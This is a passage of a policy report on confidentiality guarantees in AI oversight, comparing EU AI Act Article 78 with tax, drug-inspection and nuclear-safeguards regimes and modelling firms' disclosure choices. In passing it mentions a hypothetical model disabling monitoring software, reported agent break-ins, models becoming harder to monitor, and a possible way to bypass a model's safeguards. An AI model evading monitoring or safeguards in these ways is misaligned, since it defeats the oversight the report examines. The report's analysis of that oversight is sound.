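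Paragraph 5 does not define "adequate" or require anyone to publish an assessment. EU data protection law is stricter, because the Commission must adopt and publish a formal decision that a country's law is adequate before personal data can flow freely there on that basis. A customer's email address is therefore subject to a more careful transfer procedure than Orrin's training methods. Paragraph 5 also does not require the authority to tell Orrin about a transfer, or expressly forbid the recipient to pass the data on. An arrangement could include both rules, but one that omitted them could still be described as adequate.

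The wording also limits who can receive data, because it refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of a government department, tests models but does not regulate them, and an international inspectorate would not be an authority of any country. The EU would need a separate legal basis, such as a treaty, to send Orrin's file to either.

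Neither the Commission nor any member state appears to have announced an arrangement under paragraph 5. The closest is a November 2024 agreement between the EU's AI Office and Singapore's AI safety institute, described in MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*. It provides for joint evaluations of general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Singapore-EU declaration to strengthen collaboration on AI safety*, but the two sides can evaluate models already on sale without exchanging any firm's secrets. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office also ran cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise with other countries' institutes. There is no public sign that the EU sends confidential files to these foreign testers.

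The drafters may not have thought much about foreign recipients. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains Article 78 in the Act's preamble, justifies confidentiality by the need for trust between authorities "on Union and national level".

### Tax data and the Bulgarian breach

Tax authorities send each other confidential data on a far larger scale. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks report the accounts of customers who live abroad to their own tax authority, which passes the details to the customer's country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. Before a country receives any data, experts from other tax authorities, working through a body called the Global Forum, review its secrecy law, information security and penalties for leaks. A country that fails the review has to send data but receives none until it improves.

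The rules still apply after the data has been transferred. A recipient needs the supplier's permission before it passes data to a third country. It must report any breach at once to the secretariat that coordinates the exchange. A partner can suspend its own transfers immediately.

In July 2019, an intruder took records on about five million people from the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria, a country of about seven million, and sent many of them to journalists. The stolen files reportedly included data from other European tax authorities. That October, the Swiss tax administration listed Bulgaria among the countries that sent it data but received none because they did not meet international requirements for confidentiality and security. A year earlier, it had excluded only Cyprus and Romania for that reason. Under Directive 2021/514, an EU member state may now suspend data exchanges with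 another member that has suffered a breach.

Bulgaria had been receiving data before the theft, so it had presumably passed a review, which did not prevent the breach. But its partners could lawfully stop sending data, and at least one did. Bulgaria could then regain access by repairing its systems, without having to win a diplomatic argument.

Switzerland lost nothing from the suspension, however, because Bulgaria still had to send it data. Most states have no frontier AI developers and so nothing to send. Cutting one of them off from a warning about a dangerous model could leave its hospitals and banks exposed, so an AI treaty would probably have to let every member keep receiving warnings and suspend only the technical detail.

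The tax convention also lets a state refuse to supply information that would reveal a trade secret. The same exception in an AI treaty would almost certainly let states withhold most of the information the treaty was meant to obtain.

### Trade secrets in medicine inspections

Drug regulators exchange trade secrets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts inspect factories around the world, often the same ones, and an inspection report can describe how a company makes its product. The two sides had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but the FDA normally removed trade secrets first. In August 2017, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a commitment that let the FDA share complete inspection reports with EU regulators. Mutual recognition of inspections began that November with eight member states, and by July 2019 the FDA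 had accepted the inspectorates of all 28.

The American statute behind this arrangement, which Congress amended in 2012, has stricter conditions than paragraph 5 of Article 78:

- The FDA's commissioner must personally certify that the foreign government has both the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets.
- The foreign government must promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the company agrees or the American health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
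- The FDA must have reason to believe that the foreign government could have obtained the inspection information itself.
- The recipient may use it only for civil regulation.

The third condition would be particularly useful for AI. If Orrin sells its model in Europe, the Commission can already demand the technical documentation, so fewer new people would see it if another regulator shared it with the Commission. A state where Orrin does no business would fail the condition. The fourth condition would prohibit Norland's armed forces from seeing the file, though it might not stop them in practice.

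An authority's ability to keep secrets can change after it is certified. Intruders stole vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020, three years after the confidentiality commitment, but the FDA does not appear to have suspended the exchange of data. Both regulators save money by relying on each other's inspections, and neither sells medicines. These two facts probably do as much to sustain the arrangement as the legal conditions do.

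### How nuclear inspectors won over West Germany and Japan

Inspectors from competing countries were a central worry in the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but did not require this of the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would pass their designs to foreign competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson addressed part of the complaint by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections.

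The model inspection agreement that the IAEA's members negotiated in 1970 and 1971 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A state can keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it, and can object to an individual inspector. Routine inspections concentrate on certain "strategic points" where inspectors can measure the flow of nuclear material, so they can check how much uranium enters and leaves a plant without studying the machinery in between. West German researchers at Karlsruhe had promoted this approach.

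The agreement also forbids the IAEA from passing what it learns to other states. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which currently has 35 member states, but only as far as its duties require. This is nearly the opposite of the OPCW's practice of routinely circulating data. The IAEA's rule would suit Orrin much better, because Norland would not see the computation total.

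West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and the guarantees may have helped. But both countries also depended on the United States for military protection and nuclear fuel, and the US government wanted them to join. Their ratification shows that states with valuable industrial secrets can accept inspection on such terms, but not that the secrecy rules persuaded them to.

### Iran's accusation in 2025

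The most serious recent dispute over IAEA confidentiality involves military secrets. In June 2025, Iranian officials and state media accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. They cited documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. The agency did not accept the charge, and no independent inquiry appears to have published evidence for it. Israel had other sources of information about the programme, including a large archive of nuclear documents that its agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

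In a May 2025 report to its Board, the IAEA found that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in June that this had happened some years earlier. Iran rejected the finding. If the agency was right, a state under inspection could have used the inspectors' own documents to learn what they suspected.

Several other events preceded Iran's suspension of cooperation. On 12 June the Board declared that Iran had breached its inspection obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament voted for the suspension three days later, and President Masoud Pezeshkian brought the law into force on 2 July. The law made further inspections depend on the security of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. Iranian officials also complained that the Board's resolution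 had given Israel a pretext to attack.

The bombing is enough to explain the suspension, so the case is weak evidence that a suspected leak can end an inspection regime. Sanctions are also a possible explanation for the later breakdown, since Iran abandoned a September agreement with the agency on resuming inspections after the UN restored them. But the accusation was useful to Iran whether or not it was true, because the agency could not easily disprove it. An AI inspectorate could reduce this danger by keeping an access log that outside auditors can check. If Norland accused it of leaking Orrin's report, the auditors could at least establish who had opened the file.

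### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The arrangement gives Britain no legal right to the models, so its access depends on the developers and, since 2026, on the US government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The US lifts the restriction |
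| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only, without giving it to AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both firms to withhold new models from AISI |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |

The June order had already shown how quickly allies could lose access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order cited national security and that officials also disagreed with the company about a possible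 way to bypass the model's safeguards.

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American bodies had vetted it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week, even though OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical".

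The White House request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's account of it, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said it also wanted the first look "because they're American companies", and described this as its standing policy for new frontier models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same security aim.

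The stated reasons were security and national priority. No American official quoted in these reports accused AISI of leaking a model or storing one badly. The security concern was about timing. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and the White House wanted American defenders to have it first. If AISI had offered more secure storage or longer prison sentences for leaks, it would have met neither objection.

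The claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess. It could be true of Astra if American officials had finished their review before AISI began, but nobody has published the order of the tests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that American officials wanted to review the September models before the firms shared them with international partners, although both firms had launched them two days before the news broke. AISI could presumably use the public versions like any customer, but it stood to lose earlier or deeper access, such as versions with fewer safeguards.

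Accounts also differ on whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, which prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic had left AISI out more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. Either the White House had asked earlier in private, or Anthropic acted first, perhaps because it expected an objection.

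In October the administration restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph's account. The White House gave no public explanation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, interprets the change as a softer attitude to international safety work. None of these accounts suggests that Britain offered new confidentiality terms. The minister's personal appeal, rather than the institute's record of handling secret models, seems to have restored access.

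Politics may have mattered more than either stated reason. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If that was the real objection, a British promise of secrecy would not have addressed it.

The reversal left the rules unclear. Two days after the news, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models may or may not forbid developers to share them with foreign governments. AISI could therefore lose access again with the next model. Chatham House argued in July that restrictions on allied safety institutes weaken the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. AISI may also not be a thief's first target. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey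 Irving, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves "do not have security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models".

### Confidentiality in draft AI treaties

Draft AI treaties contain much less about confidentiality than the chemical and nuclear agreements do. The 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would require the part of its inspectorate that gathers information to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. That part would also have to keep a secure channel for reports, which people could use anonymously. The wording on secrets resembles the IAEA's general duty, but the IAEA's members added detailed rules on which documents stay at the plant, which inspectors a state can refuse and what the Board may see.

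The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, asks its parties to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no inspectorate and does not oblige states to send each other firms' technical files, so it has little need for an annex on secrecy. The superintelligence draft needs one much more, because its inspectors might rerun parts of a company's training.

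Negotiators could add a few rules from the older agreements to the treaty. The inspectorate would give other members its conclusions but keep the evidence, as the IAEA does. It would need the supplying state's permission for any further transfer, as tax agreements require. Recipients of technical detail would first have to pass an outside security review, and after a breach they would lose access until they passed another. The three older systems give the firm little role, so the treaty should also require the home authority to notify Orrin before technical detail leaves the country, except in an emergency.

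### When a promise is enough

A promise of secrecy can reduce the chance that a recipient loses the data. It cannot reduce what the sender loses when the recipient reads the data and obeys every rule. The difference explains most of these cases, and simple arithmetic makes it clearer. Let *B* be the benefit to a state of sharing, *p* the chance that the recipient leaks the data, *L* the damage from a leak, and *R* the advantage the sender gives up merely by letting the recipient read it. Sharing is worthwhile if

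*B* > *pL* + *R*.

Suppose *B* is 50, *L* is 1,000 and *p* is 10 per cent. The expected damage from a leak is 100, so the state refuses to share the data even if *R* is zero. If a security review reduces *p* to 1 per cent, the expected damage falls to 10, and the state shares the data as long as *R* is below 40. If *R* is 200, it refuses even when a leak is impossible. No government has figures this precise, but officials can usually tell whether they are worried about a leak or about *R*.

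In tax, *R* is close to zero. Switzerland loses nothing when Bulgarian officials read about a Bulgarian resident's bank account, so its decision depended on Bulgaria's security. Drug regulators are in much the same position. West Germany and Japan faced a higher *R* because even an honest inspector might come from a competing country. Negotiators reduced it by limiting what inspectors could see and letting states reject individual inspectors.

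The US administration's stated objection to giving Britain access was that American defenders would lose their head start. That objection would no longer apply once the defenders had finished their work, so a published rule giving allies access after, say, a 30-day American review would address it better than any secrecy clause. AISI would still test later than it would like, possibly after release, and the rule would fail if the administration's real objection was to foreign testing itself.

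Between the United States and China, *R* would dominate for training methods and weights, since each would expect the other's engineers and armed forces to learn from them. The remaining option is to send less. A rival learns very little from a technical check's yes-or-no answer, provided both sides trust the equipment. An urgent warning may also be worth sending without any guarantee. If Orrin's model had started to disable monitoring software in customers' systems, Orrin's government would gain from telling even a hostile state how to recognise the fault, because an accident there could spread back across the border.

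## Whether confidentiality guarantees change what firms disclose

A firm asked for data weighs much the same considerations as a state deciding whether to share a file. Supporters of confidentiality rules usually argue that firms disclose more to regulators they trust to keep the information secret. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from outside AI, and no study appears to separate the effect of a confidentiality guarantee from other influences on what firms disclose.

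### A model of the firm's choice

Suppose an authority demands a file from Orrin, which can either report everything or quietly leave something out. Let *p* be the added chance of a leak if Orrin reports, *L* the loss from a leak, *c* the cost of reporting, *q* the chance that the authority catches Orrin withholding, and *F* the fine. Orrin gains by reporting fully if

*pL* + *c* < *qF*.

If Orrin's turnover is €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent is €300 million. With *q* at 0.5, the expected fine is €150 million. If a leak would cost Orrin €5 billion and reporting itself costs nothing, full reporting pays only if *p* is below 3 per cent (150 ÷ 5,000).

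The loss depends heavily on what leaks. A rival that learned Orrin's computation total would still have to build a model, whereas a thief with the weights would already have one. If a leak of the total would cost Orrin €50 million, Orrin would report it even if a leak were certain. A leak of the weights might cost €10 billion. Orrin can't pretend that its model has no weights, so it would have to refuse openly, which puts *q* close to 1. Orrin would then be better off handing them over only if *p* is below 3 per cent.

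A guarantee changes the decision only for items in a middle range of value. Suppose a new secrecy law cuts *p* from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, with *q* still at 0.5 and *c* at zero. Orrin would have reported anything worth less than €3 billion anyway, and it would still withhold anything worth more than €15 billion. Most routine figures that authorities collect are probably worth far less than €3 billion. If the model is roughly right, better secrecy should matter most for training methods, code and weights, and hardly at all for a chip count.

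Better detection, like better secrecy, can lead firms to disclose more. If *q* rose from 0.5 to 1, Orrin would hand over the €5 billion file at any *p* below 6 per cent. In the EU, *q* may be low. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what firms declare about themselves, and who want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. If *q* were 0.1, Orrin would hand over the file only if *p* were below 0.6 per cent.

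The model omits reputation, which probably favours reporting, since customers and other regulators may stop trusting a firm caught hiding a test result. It also omits penalties other than fines. In serious cases the Commission can have an AI model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, and losing European sales could cost Orrin far more than €300 million. But 3 per cent is the maximum fine, and a first offence might attract much less. Firms also seldom choose between telling everything and telling nothing, since they can answer a question accurately and still leave out the detail that would make the answer useful.

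The most important omission is what the authority does after reading the file. If the file shows that Orrin broke the law, Orrin may have to pay a fine, delay a release or redo its safety work. Call the expected cost of this *D*. Full reporting then pays only if

*pL* + *c* + *D* < *qF*.

A secrecy rule lowers *p* but does nothing about *D*.

### Chemical firms and drug firms

Two American industries faced similar treaties within a few years of each other and took opposite positions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical industry body, lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. According to Greco, many Western chemical associations had already offered at a conference in Canberra to monitor and regulate themselves, and in June 1991 they jointly gave negotiators proposals for checking that plants were not making weapons.

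The drug industry opposed a comparable plan for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and from 1995 its member states negotiated a protocol that would have created one. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, a trade association, objected to routine visits to its members' plants. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, arguing that it would put confidential business information and national security at risk and would do little to catch cheats.

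The draft protocol's confidentiality rules drew on the chemical ones. One industry was supportive and the other was opposed even though the promises were similar, which suggests that the promises alone were not enough to win support.

One likely reason is that drug companies had more to lose. A thief can grow a microbe from a trace, so a swab from a fermentation tank could carry away part of the product. Chemical companies also stood to gain from the treaty. The Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the chemical industry's association estimated that staying out could cost American exporters as much as $600 million a year. Greco adds that chemical plants were already used to health and environmental monitoring, but drug plants had inspectors too, so this explains less than it seems to.

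The two cases differ in many ways, and the US government had its own reasons for rejecting the protocol, including the protection of its biodefence work. The chemical association also backed the treaty more than a year before Congress passed the Act that made leaking a crime and offered compensation, which counts against explaining its support by those guarantees alone. Lobby groups' positions show what industries would accept in principle, but not how much any company later told an inspector.

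### Aviation safety reports

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust it because it also punished them. In 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares anything, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, so people do use it, but there is no parallel system without confidentiality to show how many they would have filed anyway.

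A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers and pilots a confidential way to report incidents. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, later wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law kept the reports out of reach of public access requests and made it an offence for officials to disclose them. But it also protected people who reported in time from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. In the terms of the model, Denmark lowered *p* and *D* and raised *qF* in the same year, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from secrecy.

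The reporters were also individuals who feared for their licences, whereas Orrin fears Tessel. An American programme for airline data is closer to Orrin's position. Airlines voluntarily give flight records to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, which combines them so that the FAA sees patterns across the industry and not one airline's errors. Competing companies are evidently willing to pool sensitive data through an intermediary that can't fine them, though this programme, too, protects them from both leaks and penalties.

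### Redactions in company filings

Economists have studied firms' secrecy more directly through the contracts that companies file with the SEC. Listed companies must publish their important contracts but may black out details that would help competitors. Until 2019, they had to ask the SEC for permission to do this and show it the full text.

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, compared companies that redacted information with companies that did not. Companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact, as one would expect if they were protecting real secrets. The shares of companies that redacted also became more expensive to trade, because investors worried about what others might know. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016), in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, found that nearly 40 per cent of companies redacted something when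 they first sold shares to the public, and that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount. They probably valued the information they withheld, since they accepted a lower price to keep it secret.

In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) found signs that some companies abuse the redaction procedure.

These studies compare firms that chose to redact with firms that did not, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) has a stronger design. It uses something close to an experiment: American state courts adopted, at different times, a doctrine that makes it easier to stop employees from taking secrets to a competitor. After the change, firms in the affected states disclosed less about who their customers were. Stronger legal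 protection for secrets in general can therefore make firms less open with the public.

This research measures what companies kept from investors and rivals, not how candid they were with the SEC, which already had the full contracts. It supports the claim that competition makes firms secretive, but it doesn't show whether a stronger confidentiality guarantee would have led firms to tell the SEC more.

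### The American proposal on compute reporting

The US came close to testing this directly with AI companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. It would then have asked who held the weights, how the company protected them and how the model had done in adversarial tests.

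The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that already contained a confidentiality guarantee. If a firm asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its information unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison.

The department nevertheless asked for comments on how it should collect and store the data. Industry groups asked for better safeguards, less frequent reports and clearer definitions. Their comments show that the existing guarantee did not end their worries, but they are weak evidence of how firms behave. A firm loses nothing by asking for more protection, and a firm that dislikes a rule has good reason to list all its objections.

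President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. It had run a pilot survey of companies in 2024 but did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to keep detailed records for the authorities, and those with the most capable models also send the EU's AI Office reports on those models' risks and security. By early August, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

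Google signed, although its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

xAI accepted the chapter that asks for some of the most sensitive material, which suggests that fear of leaks from the Commission did not decide its choice. It later sued California over a requirement to publish a summary of training data. Both decisions could mean that xAI objects more to sharing information with the public or copyright holders than with a regulator, but they could also mean that it simply objects to copyright rules. Companies do not always give their real reasons in public.

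The signatures are not evidence of the guarantee's effect, because confidentiality under Article 78 applies equally to companies whether or not they sign. Companies also have other reasons to sign, such as a simpler relationship with the AI Office.

### The first EU requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026 and used its power to demand information three weeks later. It sent the first requests to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients.

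In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose company represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office still prefers to start with informal discussions.

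The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins that summer are more revealing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk writes that the Commission wanted to know by November how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

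OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, and a European Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

Article 78 presumably protected the volunteered documents as well as the formal replies, so the promise of secrecy stayed the same, but an incomplete or misleading reply could now lead to a fine. If the replies turn out to be much fuller than the documents, that would suggest that *qF* had more effect than any reduction in *p*. The comparison would be imperfect because formal questions are also more specific, and a company may volunteer little because it doesn't know what the regulator wants.

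Nobody has published the answers from the 30 or more other providers, and no company appears to have announced that it refused on grounds of secrecy. The public record therefore can't yet show whether the guarantee in Article 78 is working.

### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic's dealings with METR in 2026 come closest to showing what a firm will reveal in confidence but not in public. METR is a nonprofit, not a public authority, and can't demand information or impose fines, so *F* is zero. Anthropic took part because it expected some other benefit, such as credibility.

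*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The private material differed from the public version in substance. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was slightly below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

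In this case, Anthropic described the same subject to two audiences in the same month, and it was franker with the one that had agreed to redactions. This is good evidence that confidentiality affects what a firm will say. It is weaker evidence about guarantees from governments, because Anthropic chose its examiner and had redaction rights that no authority is likely to offer. The case also involves only one company, which had volunteered.

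Anthropic also did not require a perfect security record. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that in March intruders had stolen a key for using public models, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believed nobody had reached sensitive information, but regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic kept cooperating for two months after the announcement.

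The arrangement left readers unable to check the result, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11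 December.

The request is unusually close to a test of whether confidentiality affects disclosure, because it seeks the same document under a different offer of secrecy. Anthropic had not publicly answered by 6 December. A refusal would be hard to interpret because the committee's promise is weaker than a regulator's. British members of parliament can't be sued for what they say in parliamentary proceedings, so Anthropic would have no claim if one of them read out a passage. Agreement would also be hard to interpret, since Anthropic has to consider how a second refusal would look.

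### Secrecy as an excuse

Critics of secrecy rules argue that firms invoke trade secrets mainly to avoid scrutiny, in which case stronger guarantees would achieve little. In the model, this is true of some firms. Suppose Orrin's file reveals a violation that would cost it €200 million if the authority found out. The expected fine for withholding the file is only €150 million, so Orrin would withhold it even if a leak were impossible. Research on redacted contracts suggests that some companies behave this way. Byrne makes a related complaint in the letter, writing that Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

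But some firms have valuable secrets and no violation to hide, and a guarantee can change their decision. The authority can then also infer more about the firms that still refuse. Suppose that, of ten developers, five report in full, three refuse because they fear a leak, and two refuse because they have broken the rules. An authority that investigates a refusal at random has a 40 per cent chance of picking a rule-breaker. If a better guarantee persuades the three worried firms to report, both remaining refusals come from rule-breakers. This works only when rule-breakers refuse openly instead of submitting incomplete reports.

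Another reply to the critics is that a guarantee removes a lawful ground for refusal, as in the case of Byrne's second letter. Anthropic had objected that the passages would help rivals if they became public. Once the committee offered to keep them private, Anthropic could no longer rely on that objection alone. It would have to argue that the committee could not keep its promise, give some other reason or hand over the report. Similarly, a judge has less reason to suspend a demand for documents if strict secrecy rules apply.

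This reply is weak in a voluntary system such as the White House review, where a firm needs no reason to decline. Even under a binding law, firms can have grounds other than confidentiality for withholding information. Stanciuc notes that the AI Act exempts research and that legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during internal tests. A secrecy rule would not answer a firm's objection that the Act does not apply.

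### What a proper test would need

To isolate the effect, an authority would have to offer different guarantees to similar firms while keeping the questions and the fines the same. The AI Office could in principle have done this in August by promising half of the providers something extra, such as notice before any disclosure or a commitment to read their data only on their premises. With about 15 firms in each group, however, the test would have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50 to 95 per cent in the share of firms answering in full. Most national authorities could not run even a test of this size, because few countries have 30 providers.

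The authority would also need to know which answers were complete, and a firm that withholds information skillfully leaves no sign that anything is missing. The authority could ask about things it can check against other records, such as chip deliveries or electricity use. But under the model, firms would mostly report these figures anyway. A guarantee should matter most for training methods and failed experiments, and there the firm's own staff may be the only people who know what is missing.
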